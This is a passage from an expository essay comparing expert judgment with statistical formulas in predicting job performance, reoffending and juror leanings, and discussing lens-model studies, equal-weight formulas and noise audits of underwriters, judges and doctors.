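Kuncel and colleagues say that the formula improves prediction of job performance by more than 50%. Neumann (2021) repeats this as a 50% increase in prediction accuracy. The figure comes from dividing 0.44 by 0.28, which gives 1.57, or a 57% improvement. The improvement is 43% if the stricter estimate of 0.40 replaces 0.44.

The same result looks much less impressive as a share of variance, which is the square of the validity:

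0.44² = 0.19 and 0.28² = 0.08.

The formula therefore accounts for 19% of the differences in measured performance and the experts for 8%. That is more than twice as much, but both leave more than 80% unexplained. Squaring the validities also reconciles two accounts of Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study of first-year students. In Kuncel and colleagues' table of studies, the equation had a validity of 0.45 and the counsellors 0.35 in the sample where they differed clearly. The squares are about 0.20 and 0.12, and the difference of 0.08 matches the 8% advantage in predicted variance that Grove and Meehl reported for men.

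Variance is an awkward unit for judging practical value. Suppose that half of 100 applicants would do the job well, that the employer hires 30, and that both predictions and performance follow a bell curve. Picking at random would yield about 15 good employees, picking the 30 whom the experts rate highest would yield about 19, and picking by the formula would yield about 21. The formula's gain over chance is again about 50% larger than the experts', at roughly six extra good hires instead of four.

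We can also measure the gap by the share of pairs ranked correctly, as in the earlier example of the interviewer who ranked five employees. On the same bell-curve assumption, a validity of 0.28 means ranking the better of two applicants first 59% of the time, and a validity of 0.44 means doing so 65% of the time. For university grades, the experts would be right about 66% of pairs and the formula about 70%. These gaps are modest, at four to six percentage points, and even the formulas would get 30% to 35% of pairs wrong.

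### Offending and the quality of the evidence

The literature on predicting crime and violence is large, but its quality is poor. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, reviewed nine earlier reviews and then 46 of the studies of unstructured judgment those reviews relied on. In an unstructured judgment, the assessor decides which facts matter, gathers them and weighs them unaided. Structured methods include statistical models and risk assessment tools, which give the assessor a list of risk factors and instructions for rating them.

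In all the reviews, structured methods were more accurate than unstructured judgment, although the gap varied a great deal. Where the reviews reported AUCs, unstructured judgment scored between 0.53 and 0.67, and structured methods scored between 0.59 and 0.75, excluding models that had not been tested on new cases. Including those models would exaggerate the gap. In a 1994 meta-analysis by Douglas Mossman, clinicians predicting violence had an average AUC of 0.67. Statistical models scored 0.89 on the cases used to build them but 0.71 on other cases, which reduced their advantage over clinicians from 0.22 to 0.04.

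Mossman's figure for clinicians was higher than an earlier estimate by John Monahan. In 1981, Monahan estimated from the five studies then available that clinicians' predictions of violence were right at most a third of the time. Being right a third of the time can still be better than chance. If only one patient in ten becomes violent, the patients such a clinician identifies have more than three times the average risk.

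Viljoen and colleagues rated 89% of the 46 studies at high risk of bias. About two thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier. More than half included no structured method, so the reviewers had compared clinicians in one study with formulas in another, often with different kinds of offenders and lengths of follow-up. Only a third of the studies collected explicit judgments of risk. Many used a legal decision instead, such as whether to release a prisoner, and counted release as a prediction of low risk, although a judge may release someone because the offence was minor or the jail is full.

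Most of these flaws would make people look worse than they are. When clinicians think a patient is dangerous, they may increase supervision or treatment, and if this prevents an assault, the prediction counts as an error. This could happen in the 84% of studies where the unstructured judgments came from real practice, whereas researchers made all the structured ratings only for research. Testing models on the cases used to build them also exaggerated the gap. At least one flaw worked in the other direction. In four studies, the clinicians saw standardised psychological test results before making their supposedly unstructured judgments.

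The broad meta-analyses share part of this problem, since they drew on some of the same studies. According to Viljoen and colleagues, the comparison for offending in Ægisdóttir's review came from four studies and showed a difference of 0.17 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. The review is sometimes cited instead for a 17% advantage for statistical methods in predicting violence or crime. Ægisdóttir's team called the evidence for statistical methods "not overwhelming" and found a smaller gap when clinicians knew the base rate.

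In their 2021 review, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues expected the tools to be more accurate than unstructured judgment but thought that nobody had shown it properly. They then did the comparison themselves in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025), registering their plan in advance and accepting only studies that had tested both methods directly against each other. They found 31 studies, with 169 effect sizes from 45,673 judgments. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgment did. This result held after the analysis allowed for risk of bias, and across different populations, settings and ways of measuring the outcome.

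This largely settles which method is more accurate, but with tens of thousands of judgments, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Some of the published figures for tools may also be too high. According to Palo Alto University, Singh, Grann and Fazel found in a 2013 meta-analysis that studies by a tool's own designers reported validity about twice as high as independent studies did.

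Robert Holt's objection about unequal preparation can be raised even against a direct comparison of a tool with an unaided clinician, because only the tool comes with the relevant facts already chosen. A 2008 meta-analysis by Laura Guy, included in the 2021 review, suggests that this matters. The average AUC was 0.58 for unstructured judgment, 0.67 for tools with a fixed scoring formula, and 0.68 for tools that list the risk factors but leave the final weighing to the assessor. These figures come from different sets of studies, so they are only suggestive, but people who used a good list seem to have done about as well as the formulas.

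The size of the gap depends partly on what people have had a chance to learn, even when they and the formula have the same facts about each case. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave lay volunteers online short descriptions of real defendants, and they predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. The volunteers learned after each of their 50 predictions whether they had been right. Viljoen and colleagues point out that practising clinicians seldom if ever get such feedback. In a new study by Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues in 2020, the tools did significantly better than participants who received no feedback.

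### A contest with jury consultants

The same issue affects a study of professionals who advise lawyers on which jurors to accept. In *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026) recruited 410 people online as mock jurors in one wrongful dismissal case. The jurors answered questions about their background and attitudes, read a summary of the case, and gave a verdict for the plaintiff or the defence. The analysis excluded jurors who chose neither side.

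Three jury consultants read the questionnaires and the case materials and predicted which way each juror would lean. Two machine-learning models also predicted each juror's leaning, using 29 items of information. One was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The other was a nearest-neighbours model, which finds the most similar jurors among those whose verdicts it already has and predicts that the new juror will vote as most of them did. The researchers built both models on 273 jurors and tested them on the remaining 137.

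The majority vote of the consultants was right for 69.3% of the test jurors, the random forest for 81.8% and nearest neighbours for 79.6%. The paper's figures imply that always predicting the most common verdict would have been right for about 57%. The consultants improved on that by 12 points and the random forest by 25. For 25 jurors, either the consultants or the random forest was right but not both, and the random forest was right for 21 of them. Its lead over the consultants was about 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 20 points.

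The consultants and the models had the same facts about each test juror, but the models had also learned from the answers and verdicts of 273 other jurors in the same case. The consultants had seen no verdicts in it, so Murthy and colleagues' description of the two sides as working under identical informational constraints is true only of the facts about each test juror. The random forest could use the earlier jurors to estimate, for instance, how much someone's opinion of diversity programmes would matter in this dispute, while the consultants had to guess from general experience. The consultants' predictions were therefore close to what Holt called naive clinical prediction.

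A fairer test would let the consultants study the 273 completed questionnaires and verdicts before making their predictions. If they still scored 69%, the twelve-point gap would measure how much worse they were at using the same evidence. The current gap also includes the benefit the model got from learning from those earlier results. It comes from one civil case, in which the online volunteers did not deliberate and the consultants could not question them in person. A model trained on one dismissal case might also lose much of its advantage in a different trial, where lawyers would have no earlier jurors to learn from.

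### What the gap can and cannot bound

The hiring studies give the clearest lower bound on how much experts could improve, because the formulas had no facts that the experts lacked and Kuncel and colleagues corrected for overfitting. In predicting job performance, the formulas had a validity of 0.40 and the experts 0.28, so the experts could have improved by at least 0.12. This bound applies only to the typical expert, because the studies usually averaged many assessors together or recorded a panel's verdict. An average of 0.28 could include an assessor with a true validity of 0.45.

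Human accuracy may fall further below what is attainable than these figures show, because the formulas were simple. Most added up a handful of scores, with equal weights or with weights fitted to fewer than 300 people, which is too few to reveal most interactions between facts.

The facts also had to be in a form that a formula could use. An assessor who watches an applicant lead a group exercise sees an hour of behaviour, while the formula receives only a rating of perhaps four out of five. A method that could use the whole hour might learn more than the rating conveys, and people sometimes can too. In 12 studies pooled by *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006), physicians were better than scoring systems at distinguishing patients who would survive from those who would die.

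Finally, neither experts nor formulas could reach a perfect score, because the outcome itself is badly measured. Job performance usually means a supervisor's rating, and two supervisors may rate the same employee differently. Kuncel and colleagues use a reliability of 0.60 as an illustration, meaning that 60% of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between employees. Even someone who knew exactly how good each employee was would then reach a validity of only 0.77, the square root of 0.60. Under that assumption, the formula's 0.44 accounts for about 32% of the real differences in performance and the experts' 0.28 for about 13%. The 68% that the formula leaves unexplained includes differences that a better rule could have predicted from the applicants' files, as well as the effects of new managers, illnesses and changes of duties that nobody could have predicted from them.

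## Why simple formulas beat the experts they imitate

Most of the formulas that beat experts just added up a few scores, and the experts had the same scores and often more. How far accuracy could still improve depends partly on why the experts lost. Formulas might win because scoring by averages favours them by definition, in which case we would learn nothing about how much improvement is possible. Experts might know roughly the right rule but apply it inconsistently, in which case a checklist could help them regain much of the lost accuracy. Or simple rules might win because there is too little data to learn a complicated one, in which case experts and formulas could both be far below the best attainable accuracy.

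### Do averages favour formulas by definition?

Recht bases the claim that statistical rules win almost by definition on a more general version of the algebra that gave the ceiling for the Brier score. In place of the squared error, it allows any penalty *S*(*p*, *y*) for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a group of people with identical records all get the prediction *p*, and a fraction *q* of them have the outcome, the average penalty is

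*q* · *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) · *S*(*p*, 0).

Once the penalty is fixed, the best prediction *p* depends only on *q*, the group's outcome rate. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because the choice of measure determines the best prediction.

In the earlier example, 40% of released prisoners with a previous conviction reoffended, as did 10% of the others. Predicting those rates gave the best Brier score, and predicting that nobody would reoffend gave the best hit rate. If missing a reoffender is four times as bad as flagging someone who would not reoffend, the best policy is to flag only the prisoners with a previous conviction. Flagging them reduces the average loss in that group from 1.6 to 0.6, counting each false alarm as 1. A parole officer who has only the record can at best match these predictions.

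However, the officer can match them, and the derivation does not explain why real officers fail to. Experts also learn from past cases. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, whom Recht quotes, observed in 1952 that doctors choose a treatment based on what they have seen in earlier patients, whether two or three or twenty. A doctor with a good memory could in principle work out the same rates that appear in an actuarial table.

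Real formulas do not contain the true rates either. Recht acknowledges that nobody knows them in advance, and that past rates are only a reasonable guess, which gets worse as populations change. The derivation proves that some rule is at least as good as the expert, but not that a particular crude rule, such as Ernest Burgess's unweighted count of 21 factors, will be. It also does not show how far the expert or the crude rule is from the best rule.

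One step in the derivation points to inconsistency as a cause. The best rule gives identical files identical predictions, but people often do not, which makes them less accurate even if they are right on average. Psychologists can separate this loss of accuracy from the loss caused by weighting the facts badly.

### The lens model

The method comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose "lens model" treats an outcome and a person's judgment of it as two separate functions of the same facts. Researchers fit one linear equation that predicts the outcome from the facts, and another that predicts the expert's judgments from the same facts. The expert's validity is then

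validity = *G* · *Re* · *Rs* + *C* · √(1 − *Re*²) · √(1 − *Rs*²).

- *Re* is the correlation between the outcome and the predictions of the first equation. It is therefore the validity of the best linear formula.
- *Rs* is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the predictions of the second equation. It measures how consistently the expert follows a linear rule.
- *G* is the correlation between the two equations' predictions. It equals 1 if the expert gives the facts the same relative weights as the best linear formula.
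- *C* is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. It is positive if the expert makes good use of a pattern or fact that the equations omit.

If *Re* is 0.60, *Rs* is 0.70, *G* is 0.80 and *C* is zero, the expert's validity is 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.70, or 0.34. An equation fitted to the expert's own judgments has the same faulty weights but applies them identically every time, so *Rs* becomes 1 and validity rises to 0.48. Building this equation requires no data on outcomes. The best linear formula has a validity of 0.60, and the additional 0.12 comes from better weights.

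In this example, inconsistency accounts for 0.14 of the expert's total shortfall of 0.26, or about 55%. Its share would be larger if we corrected the weights first. That would raise validity only from 0.34 to 0.42, because the expert would still apply the new weights inconsistently, and correcting the inconsistency would then add the remaining 0.18.

The copy also discards any special insight the expert has. With these figures, the expert would need a *C* of about 0.25 to do as well as the copy. *Rs* is an imperfect measure of erratic judgment, because an expert who followed a complicated rule perfectly would also have an *Rs* below 1. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) relate *Rs* to what Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors call occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times. They also suggest 1 − *Re*², which is 0.64 here, as a measure of how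 much of the outcome nobody can predict from the facts. That works only if no nonlinear rule could predict the outcome better.

### How much a consistent copy recovers

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested formulas that imitate experts, using personality-test profiles that Paul Meehl had collected from 861 psychiatric patients at seven American hospitals and clinics. Every patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, and 29 clinical psychologists had rated each profile from least to most psychotic. Meehl chose this task, which should have favoured human insight, because clinicians believed that telling psychosis from neurosis depended on patterns among the test's scores that a simple sum would miss.

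Goldberg fitted an equation to each psychologist's ratings, using the test's 11 scores. In 25 of the 29 cases, the equation was more accurate than the psychologist. Equations fitted to half of the profiles beat the psychologists just as often on the other half. But the gains were small. The typical psychologist had a validity of 0.28 and the typical equation 0.31, while the best linear formula reached 0.46.

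The lens equation shows why the copies gained so little. Perfect consistency alone would have added about 0.07 to the typical psychologist's accuracy, but the copy lost nearly 0.05 because a linear equation could not reproduce some valid patterns the psychologists had used. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings scored 0.35, better than the typical copy, and a linear copy of that average scored slightly lower, at 0.33. Averaging cancels much of the erratic variation and keeps any valid patterns that the psychologists share.

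A linear model of a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person even when the true rule is not linear. Goldberg cites a 1961 experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to judge figures by size, shape and colour. The experimenters had built interactions into the correct rule. One learner reached a validity of 0.84, and a linear model of that learner's judgments reached 0.89.

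*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 task settings in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. (The version published in 2008 covers 249 settings.) People had an average validity of 0.55, and the formulas that imitated them 0.64. Most of the settings were laboratory tasks, often with only two or three facts to weigh, and the outcomes were unusually predictable. In the 27 settings with experts, the formulas had almost no advantage, at 0.51 against 0.49.

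The experts were slightly more consistent than novices, so a formula copying their judgments had less inconsistency to remove. Their *C* was much higher, at 0.17 compared with 0.03, which suggests they were using something valid that the researchers had left out of the equations. Experts' weights matched the best formula less well than novices' did, but that gap disappeared once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences between the tasks.

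*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) left out studies in which people could learn from feedback during the task. In the remaining 31 studies, people had an average validity of 0.39, and the formulas that imitated them had 0.46. The formulas' advantage was 0.12 in education and 0.01 in medicine, but in business they did slightly worse than the people.

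Kaufmann and colleagues also report a much larger gain of 0.23 after correcting for measurement error and other flaws, but they subtract people's uncorrected accuracy from the copies' corrected accuracy. With both corrected, the gain is 0.17. Even this is hard to interpret, because one of the corrections removes unreliability from the human judgments, which is what a copy is supposed to do. The uncorrected gain of 0.07 is a better guide to what a school or clinic would see.

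The table shows how far each copy closes the distance between the person and the best linear formula.

| Data | Person | Consistent copy | Best linear formula | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 55% |
| Goldberg | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 17% |
| Karelaia and Hogarth, all settings | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 38% |
| Karelaia and Hogarth, experts | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 8% |
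| Kaufmann and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 21% |

These shares are probably a little too low, because overfitting exaggerates the validity of the best linear formula in small studies. But overfitting has little effect in Goldberg's data, which cover 861 patients and 11 scores, and the copy still recovered only a sixth of the distance there. Bad weights must therefore also make experts considerably less accurate.

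*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, in which pathologists rated patients' biopsy slides on nine features and then rated overall severity. The overall rating had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the pathologists' own nine ratings did predict survival, though only modestly. The pathologists had noticed useful things about the slides but lost most of that information when they combined it into an overall rating.

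### Equal and random weights

Formulas can do well even when nobody has chosen their weights carefully. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes described what he called improper linear models, whose weights are not fitted to outcomes. The weights might all be equal or be picked at random. In a 1974 paper, Dawes and Corrigan had compared formulas using random positive weights with human judges on five tasks. On average, the formulas did as well as the judges or better.

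A formula that weights every fact equally can be almost as accurate as the ideal one, provided it counts each fact in the right direction. Suppose the ideal formula gives three unrelated facts weights of 3, 2 and 1. Equal weights produce scores that correlate 0.93 with the ideal scores, so if the ideal formula has a validity of 0.50, the equal-weight formula has a validity of 0.46. If the facts correlate 0.5 with one another, as grades and test scores might, the two sets of scores correlate 0.98. But if the facts are unrelated and the equal-weight formula counts the least important one backwards, the correlation falls to 0.62.

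Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, used random weights to measure how much inconsistency reduces the accuracy of hiring judgments. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs, in three samples from two companies. They rated each candidate on seven qualities, including leadership and communication, and then gave an overall rating. Supervisors later rated the candidates' work.

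The researchers had a computer draw seven positive weights at random and apply them to every candidate, repeating this 10,000 times. In a second simulation, the computer drew new weights for each candidate, so the two methods differed only in consistency. The table gives their average validities alongside those of the other methods.

| Method | Company A | Company B, 1980–88 | Company B, 1989–99 |
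|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall ratings | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Random weights, same for all candidates | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best fitted weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Changing the weights from one candidate to the next cut validity roughly in half. At Company B, the psychologists did about as well as a computer that changed its weights for each candidate, and worse than all 10,000 sets of random weights that stayed the same for every candidate. At Company A, consistent random weights beat the psychologists in 77% of the trials, usually by very little.

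The figures in the bottom row are too high because Yu and Kuncel did not correct them for overfitting. A standard correction lowers them to about 0.18, 0.36 and 0.27. Equal weights therefore did as well as fitted ones at Company A and made up about 85% of the psychologists' shortfall at Company B in the earlier sample and 64% in the later one.

These shares are much larger than those for the copies of individual experts, partly because a copy keeps its expert's mistaken weights, while adding up the ratings replaces them with weights that at least have the right sign. Each sample also came from 23 to 30 psychologists, so the apparent inconsistency includes differences between psychologists. Using one formula for everyone removes those differences, which a single psychologist couldn't do by being more consistent. The psychologists may also have let interviews, résumés and test profiles influence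 their overall ratings. If so, the extra information didn't make them more accurate than the sum.

Dawes had found something similar in graduate admissions in a 1971 study, where applicants' previous grades alone predicted success better than an admissions committee that had much more information. A statistical cut-off would have removed 55% of the applicants the committee considered and later rejected, and none it accepted. The following year, before the University of Oregon's psychology department adopted the cut-off, Dawes secretly passed some applicants who fell below it to colleagues, choosing those who seemed to have other strengths. None received ratings high enough for admission. The test shows that the committee would have rejected these applicants anyway, but not how well they would have done as students.

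### Estimation error and new settings

Weighting every fact equally sometimes predicts better than using weights estimated from data. With few cases, the errors in the estimated weights can be larger than the real differences in importance between the facts, and ignoring those differences then improves predictions. A flexible model also includes thresholds and combinations of facts that matter together, so it has more to estimate and can fit more patterns that arose by chance.

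Some patterns are real in one place but not in another. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, prove a condition under which a linear rule is more accurate than a flexible one after a move to a new setting, such as another hospital or a later year. In their Proposition 1, the best prediction in each setting is the sum of a linear part, which stays the same, and a nonlinear part, which may change. The recorded facts have the same distribution in both settings. The flexible rule uses the linear part plus the old nonlinear part, *g*ₛ, although the correct nonlinear part in the new setting is *g*ₜ. The linear rule uses only the linear part. In the new setting, the flexible rule's mean squared error minus the linear rule's is

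average of *g*ₛ² − 2 × average of *g*ₛ*g*ₜ.

The linear rule is therefore more accurate when the average of *g*ₛ*g*ₜ is less than half the average of *g*ₛ². Roughly, this means that less than half of the old pattern remains after the move.

Suppose that a combination of test results raises or lowers a patient's expected severity score by 4 points in one hospital but by only 1 point in a second. In the second hospital, the flexible rule still adds or subtracts 4 points, so it is off by 3. The linear rule ignores the combination and is off by 1. The squared errors are 9 and 1. If the combination changed the score by 3 points in the second hospital, the flexible rule would be off by 1 and the linear rule by 3. At 2 points, the rules would tie.

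The linear rule meets the condition more easily when data are limited. If estimation errors add 8 more to the flexible rule's squared error than to the linear rule's, the two rules tie when the combination is worth 3 points in the second hospital. The flexible rule is then more accurate only if the old pattern keeps more than three quarters of its strength.

The proposition covers one simple case. Lin and colleagues note that the flexible model does better when nonlinear patterns are stable, and that a linear rule is no safer when the relationship that changes is linear. They also cite a 2019 review of clinical prediction studies in which machine learning did not consistently beat logistic regression, a standard and fairly simple statistical method. The review doesn't show whether unstable patterns were the reason.

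The proposition compares formulas with each other, but the same reasoning may apply to people. Suppose a doctor concludes from a few memorable patients that two symptoms are a bad sign when they occur together. The doctor is relying on a nonlinear pattern estimated from very little data. The pattern may be a coincidence, or it may hold only in the hospital where the doctor trained.

A simple rule can beat a complicated one and still fall well short of the best attainable accuracy. In the hospital where the combination was worth 1 point, the linear rule was more accurate, but a rule with the correct value for that hospital would have removed the remaining error. Data from many hospitals could show which patterns persist from one to another. A more capable mind would need such data too, unless it could work out from other knowledge which patterns to trust.

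### What a checklist could recover

The lens studies suggest that perfect consistency alone would close between a tenth and two fifths of the gap between a single expert and the best linear formula, and probably less than a quarter for experienced professionals. A checklist can close more of the gap because it also specifies which facts count and in which direction. In Goldberg's data, a formula that added three of the test's scores and subtracted two others had a validity of 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.46 for any linear formula. Someone first had to identify which five scores to use, but anyone could then have applied the formula by hand.

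Experts can use a checklist and still make the final judgment themselves. In Laura Guy's meta-analysis, assessors who did this with a fixed list of risk factors performed about as well as formulas. People can also learn to weigh the facts better. Karelaia and Hogarth found that performance improved more when people learned how the facts related to the outcome, while learning only how each case turned out made no detectable difference.

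People do not always follow a good rule when they have one. In a 1986 experiment that Dawes and colleagues describe, participants picked the winners of a baseball award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Always picking that player would have given 14 correct answers, but participants averaged fewer. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than the others, apparently because they used the rule less often.

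A good checklist would therefore close most of the gap between experts and linear formulas in cases like Goldberg's and Company B's, without requiring a more capable judge. Further improvement would have to come from better modelling or better information. There may be much more to gain, since the best linear formula in Goldberg's data left 79% of the variance in diagnosis unexplained.

The psychologists' insight would have added very little to the best linear formula. Including their average opinion as another predictor gives a validity of √(*Re*² + (1 − *Re*²)*C*²). With an *Re* of 0.46 and a *C* of 0.13 for the averaged ratings, validity rises only from 0.46 to 0.47. The remaining error could come from patterns that neither the psychologists nor the formula used, facts that the test did not record, or mistaken diagnoses. The lens model cannot separate these sources because its standard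 of comparison is a linear formula.

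## How much professionals disagree with one another

Experts lose accuracy partly through noise, the variation among their judgments of the same case. Researchers usually measure it with a noise audit, in which many professionals judge the same cases independently. An audit cannot detect bias, the professionals' average error in one direction, because measuring bias requires knowing the right answers.

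*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), a Harvard Business Review article, describes audits at two financial firms. Managers wrote realistic case files, and their staff spent about half a day putting a dollar figure on two to four of them. Everyone worked on the same day to keep word of the exercise from spreading, and the researchers didn't tell participants that the study was about consistency.

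### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Level noise comes from some judges being harsher than others in general. Pattern noise comes from judges differing about which cases are serious. Suppose Judge A gives a robber ten years and a fraudster four, while Judge B gives them four and two. A averages seven years and B three, so each is two years from the overall average of five. If general severity were the only difference, A would give nine years for the robbery and five for the fraud. A's actual sentences differ from these by one year each, and so do B's from the five years and one year that B's leniency would predict. The total variation among judges of the same case, called system noise, is then

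system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² = 2² + 1² = 5.

*Precision in the Face of Noise* applies the same division to disagreement among cancer doctors who outline tumours for radiotherapy. A doctor who draws larger outlines than colleagues around every tumour adds level noise, and one who does so only for certain types of tumour adds pattern noise.

Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that comes from passing influences, such as fatigue or time pressure, that make one person's judgments vary from day to day. The rest, stable pattern noise, reflects lasting differences in how people react to particular kinds of case. An audit has to show people some cases twice to tell the two apart.

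### Underwriters and claims adjusters

Kahneman and his co-authors measured disagreement with an index, the average difference between two employees' figures as a percentage of the pair's average. If one employee says $600 and another $1,000, the difference is $400, the average is $800 and the index is 50%. Executives at the two firms had expected 5% to 10%. At the first firm, where about 70 people took part, the index averaged 48% and ranged from 34% to 62% across six cases. At the second, with about 50 people and four cases, it averaged 60%. Staff with at least five years in the job disagreed about as much as everyone else, with an index of 46% at the first firm and 62% at the second.

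strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that Kahneman's insurance audits found median differences of 55% among underwriters, who set premiums, and 43% among claims adjusters, who decide payouts. But Kahneman recalls a figure of about 58% for the claims staff in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). All these figures are at least four times the median guess of 828 executives from various industries, which was 10%.

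Companies can overlook this much noise because they rarely have two people do the same case. One firm discovered the problem when a customer accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices, received very different quotes and went to a competitor. Underwriters also never find out whether a premium was right. In *Try to design an approach to making a judgment* (Frueh, 2022), Kahneman says that underwriters grow confident with experience because they begin to agree with their own earlier decisions. Chess masters, who get quick and clear feedback, largely agree when they assess the same position.

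### Judges

In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) compared the sentencing of 50 federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont by sending them the same probation reports, including 20 chosen to represent the courts' ordinary cases. In an extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Of the 45 usable sentences, 12 were for at least 15 years and another 12 were for eight years or less, so a few extreme judges do not explain the spread. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all.

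These judges had no defendant in front of them, and a few gave sentences that the law did not allow, which suggests they took less care than they would have in court. Partridge and Eldridge thought this exaggerated the disagreement only slightly, since experienced judges disagreed about as much over familiar offences. Parole would have narrowed the differences in time served. In the extortion case, the earliest possible release ranged from one year to six years and eight months.

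Almost all judges were relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others, so most of the noise was pattern noise. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) reports a national survey in which interviewers gave federal judges 16 invented cases, each described by seven facts such as the crime, the offender's record and the amount of money involved. Among the 208 judges in the analysis, differences between the cases explained 45% of the variance in prison terms, and general differences in severity between judges explained 21%. Most of the remaining 34% came from judges reacting differently to the same facts, especially to whether the crime was bank robbery or fraud. That 34% also includes occasion noise, because each judge sentenced each case only once.

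The average prison term was seven years. The paper's variance figures imply that sentences for the same case had a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of a little over four years. The interviewers gave judges much less information than a real court file contains, so Clancy and colleagues treat their results as only a rough indication of disagreement in court. Both studies predate the federal sentencing guidelines, so they may not describe judges today.

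More recent studies have used real decisions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted models to one judge's rulings, and the models made many more errors on the cases of two other judges. The judges may have followed different rules, but their cases may also have differed, so this is weaker evidence than an audit. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes a way to avoid this problem. Researchers train a separate model on each region's past sentences, give all the models the same cases, and measure how much their predicted sentences differ.

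The widest range comes from asylum decisions. *Noise*, a blog review of the book by Peter (2021), reports that an applicant's chance of success could be as low as 5% or as high as 88% depending on the judge. These are the extremes, not the average disagreement. If judges receive similar cases, a gap this wide must come mostly from the judges themselves. Otherwise, some of it comes from differences among the applicants. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* similarly warns that differences between judges in criminal sentencing do not by themselves prove unwarranted disparity.

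### Doctors who see the same case twice

Medical researchers have long studied this kind of variation under names such as "inter-rater reliability". *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 studies, none of which called the variation "noise". In one, by Rutkow and colleagues, surgeons judged whether 19 patients needed surgery and later judged the same cases again. In 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed. In eight cases, fewer than 70% of the surgeons gave the majority answer. More than 95% agreed in eight of nine control cases, so the surgeons were not simply answering at random.

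The review reports these results in bands, such as 20% to 29%. At the midpoints of these bands, two surgeons would disagree about 32% of the time, and a surgeon would reverse his or her own answer about 23% of the time. By this rough calculation, most of the disagreement between surgeons was occasion noise. The Kahneman book attributes a larger share of system noise to stable patterns, so the proportions probably vary with the task.

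Other professionals also contradict themselves. Kahneman and his 2016 co-authors cite pathologists whose two ratings of the same biopsies correlated at only 0.61, and software developers whose estimates for the same task on two different days differed by 71% on average. Professionals can disagree with one another even more. Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021) cites a study from the book in which two psychiatrists independently diagnosed 426 hospital patients and agreed only half the time.

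The causes of occasion noise are harder to establish. A well-known study found that a parole board granted fewer requests as a session went on and more after a meal break. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a reply by Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard, who attribute much of this pattern to the nonrandom order of the cases. The blog post *Gaurav Sood’s review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al* endorses Sood's broader complaint that the book's recommendations rest on a selective and uncritical reading of often weak studies. These criticisms cast doubt on explanations and remedies for noise, but not on the variation that the audits measured directly.

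### Why large noise can mean a modest gain

When a question has a right answer, noise and bias both add to the error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose a group of judges estimate a quantity, and their estimates are 2 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The mean squared error of a single estimate is 2² + 6² = 40. If nine independent judges average their estimates, the bias is still 2, but the variance falls to a ninth, from 36 to 4. The mean squared error is then 8, a reduction of 80%.

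Averaging removes noise more slowly than people may expect. Kahneman said in the interview about insurance that averaging 12 underwriters would eliminate noise, but averaging 12 independent opinions only divides its standard deviation by about 3.5 (the square root of 12). If two underwriters typically differ by 50%, the averages of two panels of 12 would still typically differ by about 14%, more than the executives had expected between individual underwriters.

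The gain from averaging looks much smaller when the judges predict what will happen to individual people. Suppose the true value in the example is the average outcome for everyone with the same file, and individual outcomes vary around it with a variance of 100. Nobody can predict this variation from the file alone. The total error is then 140 for a single judge and 108 for the panel of nine. Averaging still removes 32 points, but that is only 23% of the total. A perfect judge would still have an error of 100, so the panel removes 32 of the 40 points of error that can be removed.

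Averaging the two parole officers' forecasts in the earlier example improves the Brier score only from 0.28 to 0.24, which is the best score anyone could reach from that file. Averaging the ratings of Goldberg's 29 psychologists raised the share of variance they explained only from about 8% to 12%.

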